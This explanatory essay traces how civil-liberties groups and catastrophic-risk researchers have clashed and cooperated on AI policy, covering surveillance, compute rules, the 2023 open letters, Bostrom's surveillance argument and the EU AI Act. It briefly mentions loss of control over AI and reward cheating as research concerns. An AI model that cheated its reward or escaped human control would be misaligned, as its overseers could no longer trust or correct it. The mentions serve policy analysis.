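# Coalitions between civil-liberties advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers on AI policy

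## The two communities and what they want from AI policy

Civil-liberties advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers both try to influence AI policy, chiefly in the United States. Civil-liberties groups defend privacy, free speech, due process and equal treatment. The catastrophic-risk community consists of researchers and advocacy groups concerned with AI causing mass casualties, loss of human control or extinction. The two communities often want different laws, but they sometimes act together. On 19 March 2026, the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI, which all campaign on the dangers of advanced AI, joined the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in signing a letter to Congress about surveillance. It was a sign-on letter, a public letter to lawmakers that one or two groups draft and many sign. Demand Progress'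 *133 AI, Civil Rights, Labor & Privacy Groups Urge Congress to Oppose* (2026) lists all the signatories.

People in both communities say they fear concentrated power, where so few people, firms or agencies control decisive AI capabilities that others cannot check them. This shared fear may not keep the communities allied once a bill forces one side to give something up.

### Who they are

The ACLU is the best known of the civil-liberties groups. EPIC, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) specialise in technology. All of them work mainly by suing, filing briefs in other people's cases, sending comments to regulators and lobbying legislators. Quezada and Mimbela (2026) put common questions about AI to four ACLU specialists, and the answers give a fair sample of what these groups count as harm. Hiring software can screen out people of colour,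 people with disabilities and people from low-income backgrounds. Police arrest the wrong person after a facial recognition system misidentifies a suspect. Agencies use automated systems to decide who gets benefits, often without telling the applicant. Harms like these fall on identifiable people, who can sometimes sue. The ACLU's Cody Venzke pointed out that federal anti-discrimination law applies whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

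Civil-liberties advocates primarily distrust the state, whichever party runs it. In a 2024 roadmap for a possible Kamala Harris presidency, the ACLU complained that candidates promise to rein in surveillance powers and too often break that promise once they win. Some advocates worry at least as much about business. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* urges campaigners to focus on how the AI industry works against ordinary people.

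The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety are the most prominent catastrophic-risk groups. The Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) lists biological, nuclear and cyber catastrophes, the breakdown of a shared sense of what is true, and loss of control over future AI systems that outperform people. These harms have almost no overlap with those on the ACLU's list. Most of them have not happened yet, so there is rarely anyone who can sue, and the evidence comes from tests of AI models and from expert judgement. The institute therefore funds technical safety research, advises lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and the United Nations, and runs public campaigns. It wants a pause on experiments with frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time and which laws often define by the computing power used to train them.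 It also wants a moratorium of at least 15 years on superintelligence, AI that surpasses human experts generally.

Groups concerned about catastrophic risk have begun to use litigation. In November 2026 the Alliance for Secure AI and other nonprofits sued several leading developers under California's unfair competition law, seeking to freeze new models.

The Future of Life Institute names three parties that could gather too much power: governments that use AI for what it calls "Orwellian surveillance and control", AI corporations that become near-monopolies, and AI systems themselves. An ACLU lawyer could easily agree with the first two. The communities disagree about the third, because people who take it seriously may accept quite intrusive controls that skeptics will see only as intrusions.

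The two labels are simplifications. The Alliance for Secure AI warns about advanced AI in general, but in July 2025 its communications director wrote a newspaper column attacking the data-analysis company Palantir over AI surveillance of Americans. The ACLU's 2024 roadmap included AI safeguards among its three core priorities. Some people move between the camps or belong to both, and a few groups, called bridging organisations here, regularly campaign with both communities. They include Encode, a youth-led AI advocacy group; Demand Progress, a progressive group that convened the March letter with the Project On Government Oversight; and Economic Security Project Action, which works on economic power.

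### Where their work meets

Surveillance is the older concern of the civil-liberties side. Its groups want agencies to obtain a court order before they search Americans' messages or acquire their location data. They are particularly troubled by Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad but also collects Americans' messages, and by the data broker loophole, which lets agencies buy personal data that they would need a court order to demand. Catastrophic-risk researchers came to surveillance for a different reason. The Future of Life Institute's 2024 statement describes mass surveillance as one route to an irreversible seizure of power, and does not mention warrants, Section 702 or data brokers.

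Compute governance, the second area, means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring chips, data centres and cloud customers. It appeals to catastrophic-risk researchers because training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips, and hardware is easier to track than software. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule, which would require cloud providers to identify their customers, keep records on them, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models with possible uses in cyberattacks. Allison and Triolo (2024) explained in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that the government wanted to know when foreigners did this on American machines. The Center for AI Policy, a catastrophic-risk group in Washington, suggested ways to make the rule effective, which are summarised in its *Comment on the Commerce Department's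 Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024).

Rights groups read the same proposal as a surveillance measure. CDT (2024) objected that its reporting duties ignored the Stored Communications Act, which limits when providers may hand customers' communications and records to the government. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and human rights groups, went further in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service*, warning that providers would build up large stores of personal data that governments could demand and hackers could steal. This is probably the sharpest conflict of principle between the two communities. Catastrophic-risk researchers see a record of who trains what, on which machines, as a safety tool, while rights groups see it as a file on customers whom nobody suspects of anything.

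Lab oversight covers outside checks on AI developers, such as published safety plans, incident reports, audits and whistleblower protection. The Future of Life Institute wants licensing, audits and legal liability for developers. It also grades them in its AI Safety Index, and seven experts assessed the safety practices of nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition. Civil-liberties advocates have tended to focus first on the employer, landlord or police department that uses a system. The ACLU specialists wanted strict standards wherever AI affects people's lives, and they held developers as well as users responsible for bias, so they have no objection in principle to scrutiny of the labs. But checking a hiring tool for racial bias requires a different audit from checking whether a frontier model can help with bioweapons, and a law can easily fund one kind of audit without the other.

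Licensing also raises the question of open weights, the release of a model's parameters so that anyone can download, run and change it. Open release prevents a few companies from keeping a capability to themselves, but the capability can't be recalled afterwards. In the same statement, the Future of Life Institute favours competitive markets with many participants, licensing and a pause. Those aims are in tension, and people who care mostly about corporate power may well weigh them differently from people who care mostly about extinction.

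In all three areas, much depends on which level of government makes the rules. Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Mbamalu, the ACLU's chief technology officer, quoted Venzke in 2025 describing preemption as the tool Congress was using to try to stop states from protecting people from AI. A single preemption measure can threaten both a state law on hiring software and a state law on frontier models. This makes preemption a natural target for a blocking coalition, in which groups unite to stop a measure but can keep separate agendas and need not agree on what should replace it.

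### What cooperation costs

Political scientists do not agree on what counts as a coalition. Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano (2025), in *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, reviewed 80 articles and found three definitions in use. In twelve articles, a coalition is any set of groups that take the same side. In 59 it must involve some coordinated activity, and in six it must be a formal organisation. On the loosest definition, the two AI communities form a coalition whenever their positions happen to match, which is too easy a test. A better test is how much a group gives up to cooperate, which can be divided into roughly four levels.

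1. **Signing a letter.** This takes a little staff time and commits the signer to nothing further. It does tell lawmakers that the position has wide support.
2. **Co-sponsoring a bill.** In California, for instance, an outside group can act as a bill's official sponsor, which means helping to draft it, finding witnesses and defending the text. (In Congress only members can co-sponsor, and the nearest thing for a group is a public endorsement with lobbying behind it.) The group now has to answer for compromises it may dislike.
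3. **Spending staff and money on the other side's priority.** A catastrophic-risk group that pays a lobbyist to work on data brokers has one lobbyist fewer for frontier models. The same goes for a privacy group that assigns a lawyer to whistleblower protection for lab employees.
4. **Refusing a deal that would serve oneself at the ally's expense.** Suppose Congress offered strict federal audits of frontier labs in exchange for wiping out state laws on discrimination by algorithm. A catastrophic-risk group that turned this down would give up something it badly wanted. The equivalent for a civil-liberties group might be a strong privacy law that barred states from regulating frontier developers.

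The order holds for most groups most of the time, though signing can seriously harm an organisation whose donors or government contacts object to the other signatories. The fourth step is also the hardest to observe, because groups usually make such offers in private and a group may refuse one for reasons of its own. A public offer and a recorded position against it are much better evidence than a later account of what someone was willing to give up.

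### What makes alliances last

The standard theory of policy coalitions is the advocacy coalition framework, which the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created in the 1980s. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) sets out its main parts. People hold three layers of belief: deep core beliefs about general values, policy core beliefs about a particular field, and secondary beliefs about details such as the choice of policy instrument. An advocacy coalition is a set of actors who share policy core beliefs and coordinate to a nontrivial degree. Coordination may be weak, as when groups exchange information or adjust their behaviour to a shared goal, or strong, as when they write and carry out a joint plan. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected allies and opponents to stay fairly stable for a decade or so, and expected coalition members to give up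 secondary beliefs before questioning core ones. Tests of these hypotheses have given mixed results, finding defections as well as stability.

Policy core beliefs include views about how serious a problem is and what causes it. The two AI communities share only some of these beliefs. They agree that powerful institutions need outside checks, but disagree about which danger comes first. This looks more like a coalition of convenience, which ORS Impact's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025) defines as a short-lived alliance around a specific threat or opportunity that breaks up once it has, for example, halted a harmful policy. Some of these alliances become more cohesive and last. Satoh, Gronow and colleagues (2025), in *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies*, also expect coalitions of convenience to be brief.

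AI policy is a young field, though, and the theory fits young fields less well. In *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) surveyed organisations in three new areas of Swiss policy: fracking, food waste and antibiotic resistance. Groups that agreed on core beliefs often disagreed on policy instruments, and groups frequently worked with others outside their own camp. On antibiotic resistance, five organisations formed a minority camp because they favoured different instruments from the majority. They reported 24 percent of all possible working ties with the majority camp, while members of the majority reported only 16 percent of possible ties with one another. Hanegraaff and colleagues, in *The Logic of Brokerage*, also note that interest groups sometimes team up with groups that hold opposing positions.

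I would not lean too hard on Switzerland, where politics runs on broad agreement.

Satoh and colleagues compared climate policy in nine countries and found that the more a country's institutions favour simple majority rule, the more its organisations coordinate with like-minded ones. The United States doesn't fit neatly into this pattern because of its strong federalism, but its two-party contests give groups less reason to seek their opponents' support than Swiss groups have.

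Loose alliances may depend less on shared beliefs than it first appears. Van Dyke and Amos (2017), in *Social movement coalitions*, describe a study of the American campaign for clean food in the late nineteenth century. Farmers joined because they feared big business in the East, temperance women because they thought impure food led to drink, and a consumers' league because it saw food as part of women's role in protecting the household. These different reasons widened the alliance. Groups that meet often and plan together need their beliefs to match more closely.

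Threats bring such groups together, and the alliance can end once the threat has passed. One American antiwar coalition dissolved after the Democrats won the White House, because many of its members had seen Republican leadership as the problem. Alliances can also weaken when the issues people argue about change. Feminists for Life, which opposes abortion, worked with other feminist groups in the early 1970s but had more and more trouble finding partners once abortion became a central feminist issue.

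Go-betweens help groups form coalitions. Pritoni and colleagues found that all three published tests of this idea supported it, while seven of eleven tests supported the idea that similar groups form coalitions. Three tests are very few, but Van Dyke and Amos also say that bridge builders play a large part in forming alliances and calming quarrels within them.

In *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), a study of advocates for the poor before the 1996 welfare reform, Phinney argues that groups with few resources have good reason to seek partners unlike themselves. The poorer partner may then change its demands to suit the richer one. Van Dyke and Amos cite the Ogoni people of Nigeria, who played down their main demand, indigenous autonomy, to win the support of international environmental and human rights organisations. In Wisconsin, a network of trade unions and environmental groups lasted ten years,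 long enough for its members to take up causes on which they had previously had no position. The unions supplied its staff and means of communication, and when that support declined, old differences and poor communication helped to end the network.

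## 2014 to 2023: two separate fields and the dispute over attention

When OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the two communities had no alliance. Catastrophic-risk groups drew on the research field of AI safety, while civil-liberties groups drew more on AI ethics, which studies bias and accountability in existing systems. The fields had been growing apart for most of a decade.

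### How the fields grew apart

AI safety came largely out of philosophy. A few computer scientists had worried about machines cleverer than people since the 1960s. But Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces the recent surge of interest mainly to *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and to celebrities who spoke about the same theme. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, turned the worry into an engineering programme by setting out five research problems, such as how to stop a system from earning its reward by cheating. Much of the money came from a few very rich donors. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy funded research on advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had close ties to effective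 altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and often ranks extinction risks among its top priorities.

AI ethics started from evidence of harm. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial face-analysis programs had error rates of up to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women, against less than 1 percent for lighter-skinned men. They presented it at a new conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, which became the field's main meeting place. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others. Civil-liberties groups could use such research because it documented discrimination that a court or a city council could act on.

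Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the fields had become. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Only 609 of these (9.5 percent) contained keywords from both fields. They also mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers. By their measure, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed inside one field. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9 percent of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random.

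Their claim that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people is weaker. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but shuffling the labels lowered the figure only to 52.9 percent. Most of the dependence probably reflects the usual shape of academic networks, in which a few prolific people are connected to many others. Just over half of the 4,564 authors also had work that touched both fields, so although the divide is real, more people work across it than the headline figure suggests. The study also leaves out preprints and company reports, where a good deal of safety research appears.

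### Early attempts at a truce

The dispute over attention predates ChatGPT. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* that hand-wringing about superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", such as racism and sexism in algorithms. Baum (2016), who studies catastrophic risks, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody had to choose between the two sets of dangers because some actions would address both.

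In a 2018 paper, Baum called the two sides presentists and futurists. Presentists oppose racial bias on the principle that all people count equally. Baum found it ironic that when futurists apply the same principle to everyone who might ever live, racial bias today can look minor next to the survival of humanity. He proposed that people on both sides who cared about AI's effects on society should join forces against researchers who pursued AI for its own sake. They could promote a norm of social responsibility among AI researchers, work on technical problems that present and future systems share, and bring more AI expertise into government.

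Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh made a similar case in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), arguing that policies and collaborations set up now could shape long-term outcomes, while people working on immediate problems could benefit from forecasting by those focused on the long term. Prunkl and Whittlestone, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), thought the labels themselves caused some of the trouble because people who used them conflated four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Separating these questions reveals neglected topics, such as whether injustices from today's algorithms could become permanent.

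None of these proposals required anyone to give up much. Baum looked for opportunities that "require no compromise or other sacrifice". This is sensible advice for researchers, who can work on different problems, but it is less useful to campaigners when one side considers a measure necessary and the other considers it intolerable.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom described such a measure in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

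Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass, governments might have tried to ban physics research or confiscate the world's glass. But the secret would have got out, and some people would have used it.

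The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

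- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- The world has no reliable way to solve the gravest coordination problems between states.
- People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

The danger could also come from sources other than a lone fanatic. A new weapon might give powerful states a reason to strike first, millions of people might each do a little damage that adds up to disaster, or an experiment might go wrong in a way nobody foresaw.

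Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out alternatives. He considers halting all technological progress unrealistic and catastrophic in itself, though slowing the most dangerous lines of research could help. Changing people's motives would achieve little where one determined person can cause mass destruction. He suggests that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, might cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 percent. Strong global governance could restrain states, but to stop individuals, he concludes, states would need policing good enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack, which in practice means watching everybody.

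He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends suspicious footage to officers, who can demand an explanation or dispatch police or a drone. At about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output. But it would take years to build, whereas a recipe for mass destruction could spread online within days, so states might have to build it before any specific threat appears.

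Bostrom does not recommend the Panopticon, and he chose the Orwellian name on purpose. He treats the hypothesis as an open question and acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. He concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. Critics have sometimes missed these qualifications. A reader objected that *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* presented Bostrom's scenario as a plan, and its author admitted to some sloppy language.

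Civil libertarians have good grounds to object even to the careful version. One of the main safeguards they rely on is that the state must have a reason to suspect people before searching them, and universal monitoring removes that requirement by design. Bostrom also expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He writes that if a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused such monitoring to protect a constitutional right to privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community".

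A more practical objection is that later governments could abuse the system. Bostrom quotes the privacy writer Julian Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the authorities could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras would still be there when worse people came to power. Bostrom answers that the system could require permission from several independent parties before it operated, but he leaves open how likely this is to work. He also concedes that stronger domestic surveillance could make conflict between states worse.

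Others doubted the premises of Bostrom's argument. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* points out that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe, though the argument needs only a few. The economist Robin Hanson raised an objection that is harder to answer. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had yet to see data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, and he warned against basing policy on unlikely extremes.

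Bostrom's suggestions for the near future were much milder. They included background checks for some laboratory staff, better whistleblower systems and tighter know-your-customer rules for biotech suppliers. The last of these closely resembles the rule for cloud providers that rights groups opposed in 2024.

### The letters of 2023

In 2023 the dispute moved from journals into the news, largely through open letters. In March the Future of Life Institute called on AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed (Goudarzi, 2023). *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* objected that the pause would mainly give OpenAI's competitors time to catch up, and that many signatories worked for other companies that could benefit.

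The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a well-known critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They objected to the letter. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Critics also questioned the institute's funding. The Musk Foundation had given it about $4.2 million in 2021, making the foundation the largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

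On 31 March the four researchers published a formal reply, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real, but the two sides disagreed bitterly about the reasons for such rules. The researchers complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, a remark Fox Business quoted in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

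On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called for the world to treat reducing the danger of extinction from AI as "a global priority", much like the dangers of pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The statement endorsed no particular law, so people who agreed on little else could sign it. Critics took the executives' signatures as confirmation that companies could talk about extinction without giving anything up.

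On 17 October the Knight Institute, which defends free speech, and 86 other organisations wrote to Congress that "the risks posed by AI are not theoretical" (Human Rights Watch, *US: Congress must regulate artificial intelligence to protect rights*, 2023). They cited harms from hiring software, benefits systems and facial recognition, and added that most of the people arrested after false matches were Black Americans. They asked Congress to focus on such harms and to consult the communities that suffer them. They did not mention extinction or criticise anyone for worrying about it.

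More than 100 organisations and individuals sent a more confrontational letter to British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak just before the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data organised it. The signatories complained that the summit excluded the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that it dwelt on remote existential risks. Their complaints concerned seats at the summit and time on its agenda, both of which were limited.

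### Does talk of extinction distract?

The distraction argument is strongest when applied to institutions. A committee that spends its only AI hearing on machine takeover cannot use it to examine wrongful arrests, and a foundation that funds work on one problem has less money for the other. Companies may benefit, since an executive who warns about future systems can appear responsible without changing current products. People harmed by present systems, who are disproportionately from marginalised groups, have to wait, which Roytburg and Miller call "deferred justice". EFF used a version of the distraction argument against a California bill in 2024.

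Britain's House of Lords supported the charge, calling apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warning that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The same article adds a complaint from the global South that wealthy parties in the North decide which risk matters most and overlook people who are already suffering.

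In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities at or above human level, grew out of a family of overlapping ideologies. These include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres trace these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that developers use the language of safety to evade accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

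In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They found that the community's recruitment and research reinforce each other, and that its members then spread into companies, universities and policy organisations. The eugenics argument can't by itself show that the risks are imaginary, because an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. The findings of Ahmed and colleagues are more useful to a lawmaker, who has reason to ask whether experts who agree reached their views independently.

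Defenders of catastrophic-risk research reply first that the charge needs more proof of cause and effect. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the charge into steps. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT set off the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did raise investment, critics would still have to show that investment leads to neglect of present harms.

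Another reply is that the two kinds of harm are connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how social and political damage from existing AI could worsen other threats to humanity's survival. If so, work on present harms also addresses extinction risk. Some defenders go further and treat the dispute as settled. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* rejects the distraction claim outright on the basis of one set of experiments.

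Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran those experiments online between February and June 2024 and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

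The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third studies. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than catastrophe. In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the larger third study.

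This is decent evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. But participants saw a few headlines only once, and because they rated each concern separately, they could report more worry about all of them. Legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money, so more for one issue can mean less for another. A better test of whether concern about extinction diverts institutions' attention and resources would compare hearings, grants and regulators' staffing before and after 2023. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a literature review, still lists funding, agenda-setting and regulators' attention as open questions.

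Catastrophic-risk groups have their own reasons to talk about the present. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that extinction messages have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Message tests on 1,063 people supported this view. None of those three topics is a core civil-liberties issue, so a group that took the advice might work with trade unions and parents before it worked with the ACLU.

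## 2021 to 2026: the EU AI Act

In Europe, the two communities were lobbying over the same law well before the open letters of 2023. The European Commission proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft banned a few uses of AI, imposed testing and documentation duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing, and added no requirements for most others. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each had to adopt a version of the text. They then had to agree on a common one in closed negotiations called trilogues.

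Europe's civil-liberties advocates usually call themselves digital-rights groups. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network based in Brussels, and Access Now, an international group, led their campaign. The main organisations on the catastrophic-risk side were the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance.

### What each side asked for

In November 2021, EDRi, Access Now and eight other groups drafted a statement on behalf of 114 organisations. The statement, Amnesty International's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), set out nine goals. The Commission wanted to stop police from using live facial recognition and similar tools in public places, with broad exceptions. The groups wanted the ban to have no exceptions and to cover private companies and searches of recorded footage as well. They also asked for bans on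 emotion recognition, crime prediction and the profiling of migrants. They wanted any organisation to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and the people affected to be able to demand an explanation and a remedy. None of the nine goals dealt with general-purpose models, which can be adapted to many tasks.

The Commission's draft did not deal with general-purpose systems either, and the Future of Life Institute made closing this gap its main cause. Its August 2021 position paper also called for stronger protection of fundamental rights as one of three recommendations, and illustrated the risks of general-purpose systems with GPT-3's tendency to link Muslims to violence, according to a reading note on the paper, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*. By May 2022 the institute was arguing that the Act should cover such systems by default because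 they spread into new areas faster than the EU can pass laws, according to Open Future's summary, *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022).

The campaigns came together on 25 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, when eight digital-rights groups, including EDRi and Access Now, signed the Future of Life Institute's *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022) alongside the institute and The Future Society. The signatories wanted developers of general-purpose systems to meet all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data governance and accuracy testing. They reasoned that hundreds of products may depend on one model and inherit its flaws, while the businesses that build those products can rarely inspect or change it. Their examples of such flaws were extremist content, encouragement of self-harm, anti-Muslim bias and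 leaks of personal data, and they did not mention extinction.

Fierce critics of the institute disagreed with it about why general-purpose AI was dangerous, but agreed that its developers needed legal duties. In April 2023, weeks after Timnit Gebru attacked the call for a pause, she and colleagues at DAIR joined the AI Now Institute in a policy brief arguing that the Act must not exempt general-purpose AI. More than 50 people and organisations signed it. The Mozilla Foundation's president, Mark Surman, backed the same demand and warned against "being distracted by hype".

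Civil-liberties advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers agreed on one demand but did not form a joint programme. For the start of the trilogues in mid-2023, thirteen rights groups drafted Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, and well over a hundred others signed it. The statement repeated the call for a full biometric ban and urged negotiators to reject the blanket national security exemption that the Council had added. Its last bullet point covered duties for developers of general-purpose AI. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor The Future Society signed.

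That July the institute published its own list, *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023), with five recommendations, all about general-purpose AI and its oversight. Brakel and Uuk mentioned biometric identification only as a precedent, because they wanted general-purpose systems to undergo the outside assessment that lawmakers envisaged for it. They also proposed "necessary and proportionate" know-your-customer checks, under which a developer would record what each business customer planned to do with a model, check regularly, and withdraw access if the customer misused it. The proposal resembles the cloud rule that rights groups opposed in the United States, but it is milder because the developer would mostly be watching companies that build products on its model.

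### The final negotiations

The Parliament entered the trilogues with the position that rights groups preferred. In an October 2023 letter published by Amnesty International, a group of them urged the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, to keep the limits on AI in policing, migration and national security.

A second dispute broke out in November. France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large models on which developers build general-purpose systems, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Agence Europe reported that developers would follow a code of conduct and publish technical sheets describing their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses. According to Euractiv (2023), there would be no sanctions at first. European developers such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha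 in Germany had pressed for lighter rules. The Commission then offered a compromise that kept stricter requirements for more powerful models but weakened the rules overall. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) thought the dispute could jeopardise the entire Act.

About two weeks before the last session, the Future of Life Institute and eleven other organisations, including the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and Corporate Europe Observatory, signed Avaaz's *A Call for Strong Protections of Fundamental Rights*. They demanded compulsory rights assessments for high-risk uses by companies as well as states, and no reliance on voluntary codes for general-purpose models. By signing, the institute endorsed something the digital-rights groups had wanted since 2021. The demands did not cover police facial recognition, the hardest of the rights issues to win. Each side's support for the other's demands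 in these letters belongs on the first step of the four-step scale of how demanding cooperation is.

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after 36 hours of talks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The deal kept binding rules for general-purpose models. All developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 computing operations in training, must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. (California later put some similar duties into a frontier transparency law.) The Future of Life Institute did not get compulsory outside assessments, mandatory know-your-customer checks by developers, or a separate agency, as the new AI Office became part of the Commission.

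The digital-rights groups did worse on their main demand. Police may use live facial recognition to search for victims of certain crimes, prevent threats such as terrorist attacks, and find people suspected of the most serious crimes (eucrim, *Spotlight AI Act*). The Act also exempts systems used only for national security. The groups did win a ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, a right to complain to a national authority, and compulsory rights assessments for public bodies and only some private companies. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which had helped draft the rights coalition's demands, feared that the police exceptions would open the way to mass surveillance (ECNL, *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act*). EDRi's Ella Jakubowska complained to reporters that the EU had for the first time "taken steps to legalise live public facial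 recognition" (Sawt Beirut). Access Now called the law a concession to industry and law enforcement.

This pattern suggests that negotiators may have accepted the exceptions for police in exchange for the rules on foundation models. The timing is consistent with such a trade. EPIC's *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023) lists the police and national security exceptions as one of two issues that stalled the final month of talks, the same month in which the three governments attacked the rules on foundation models. The Parliament kept most of its position on the models but conceded much of its position on the police.

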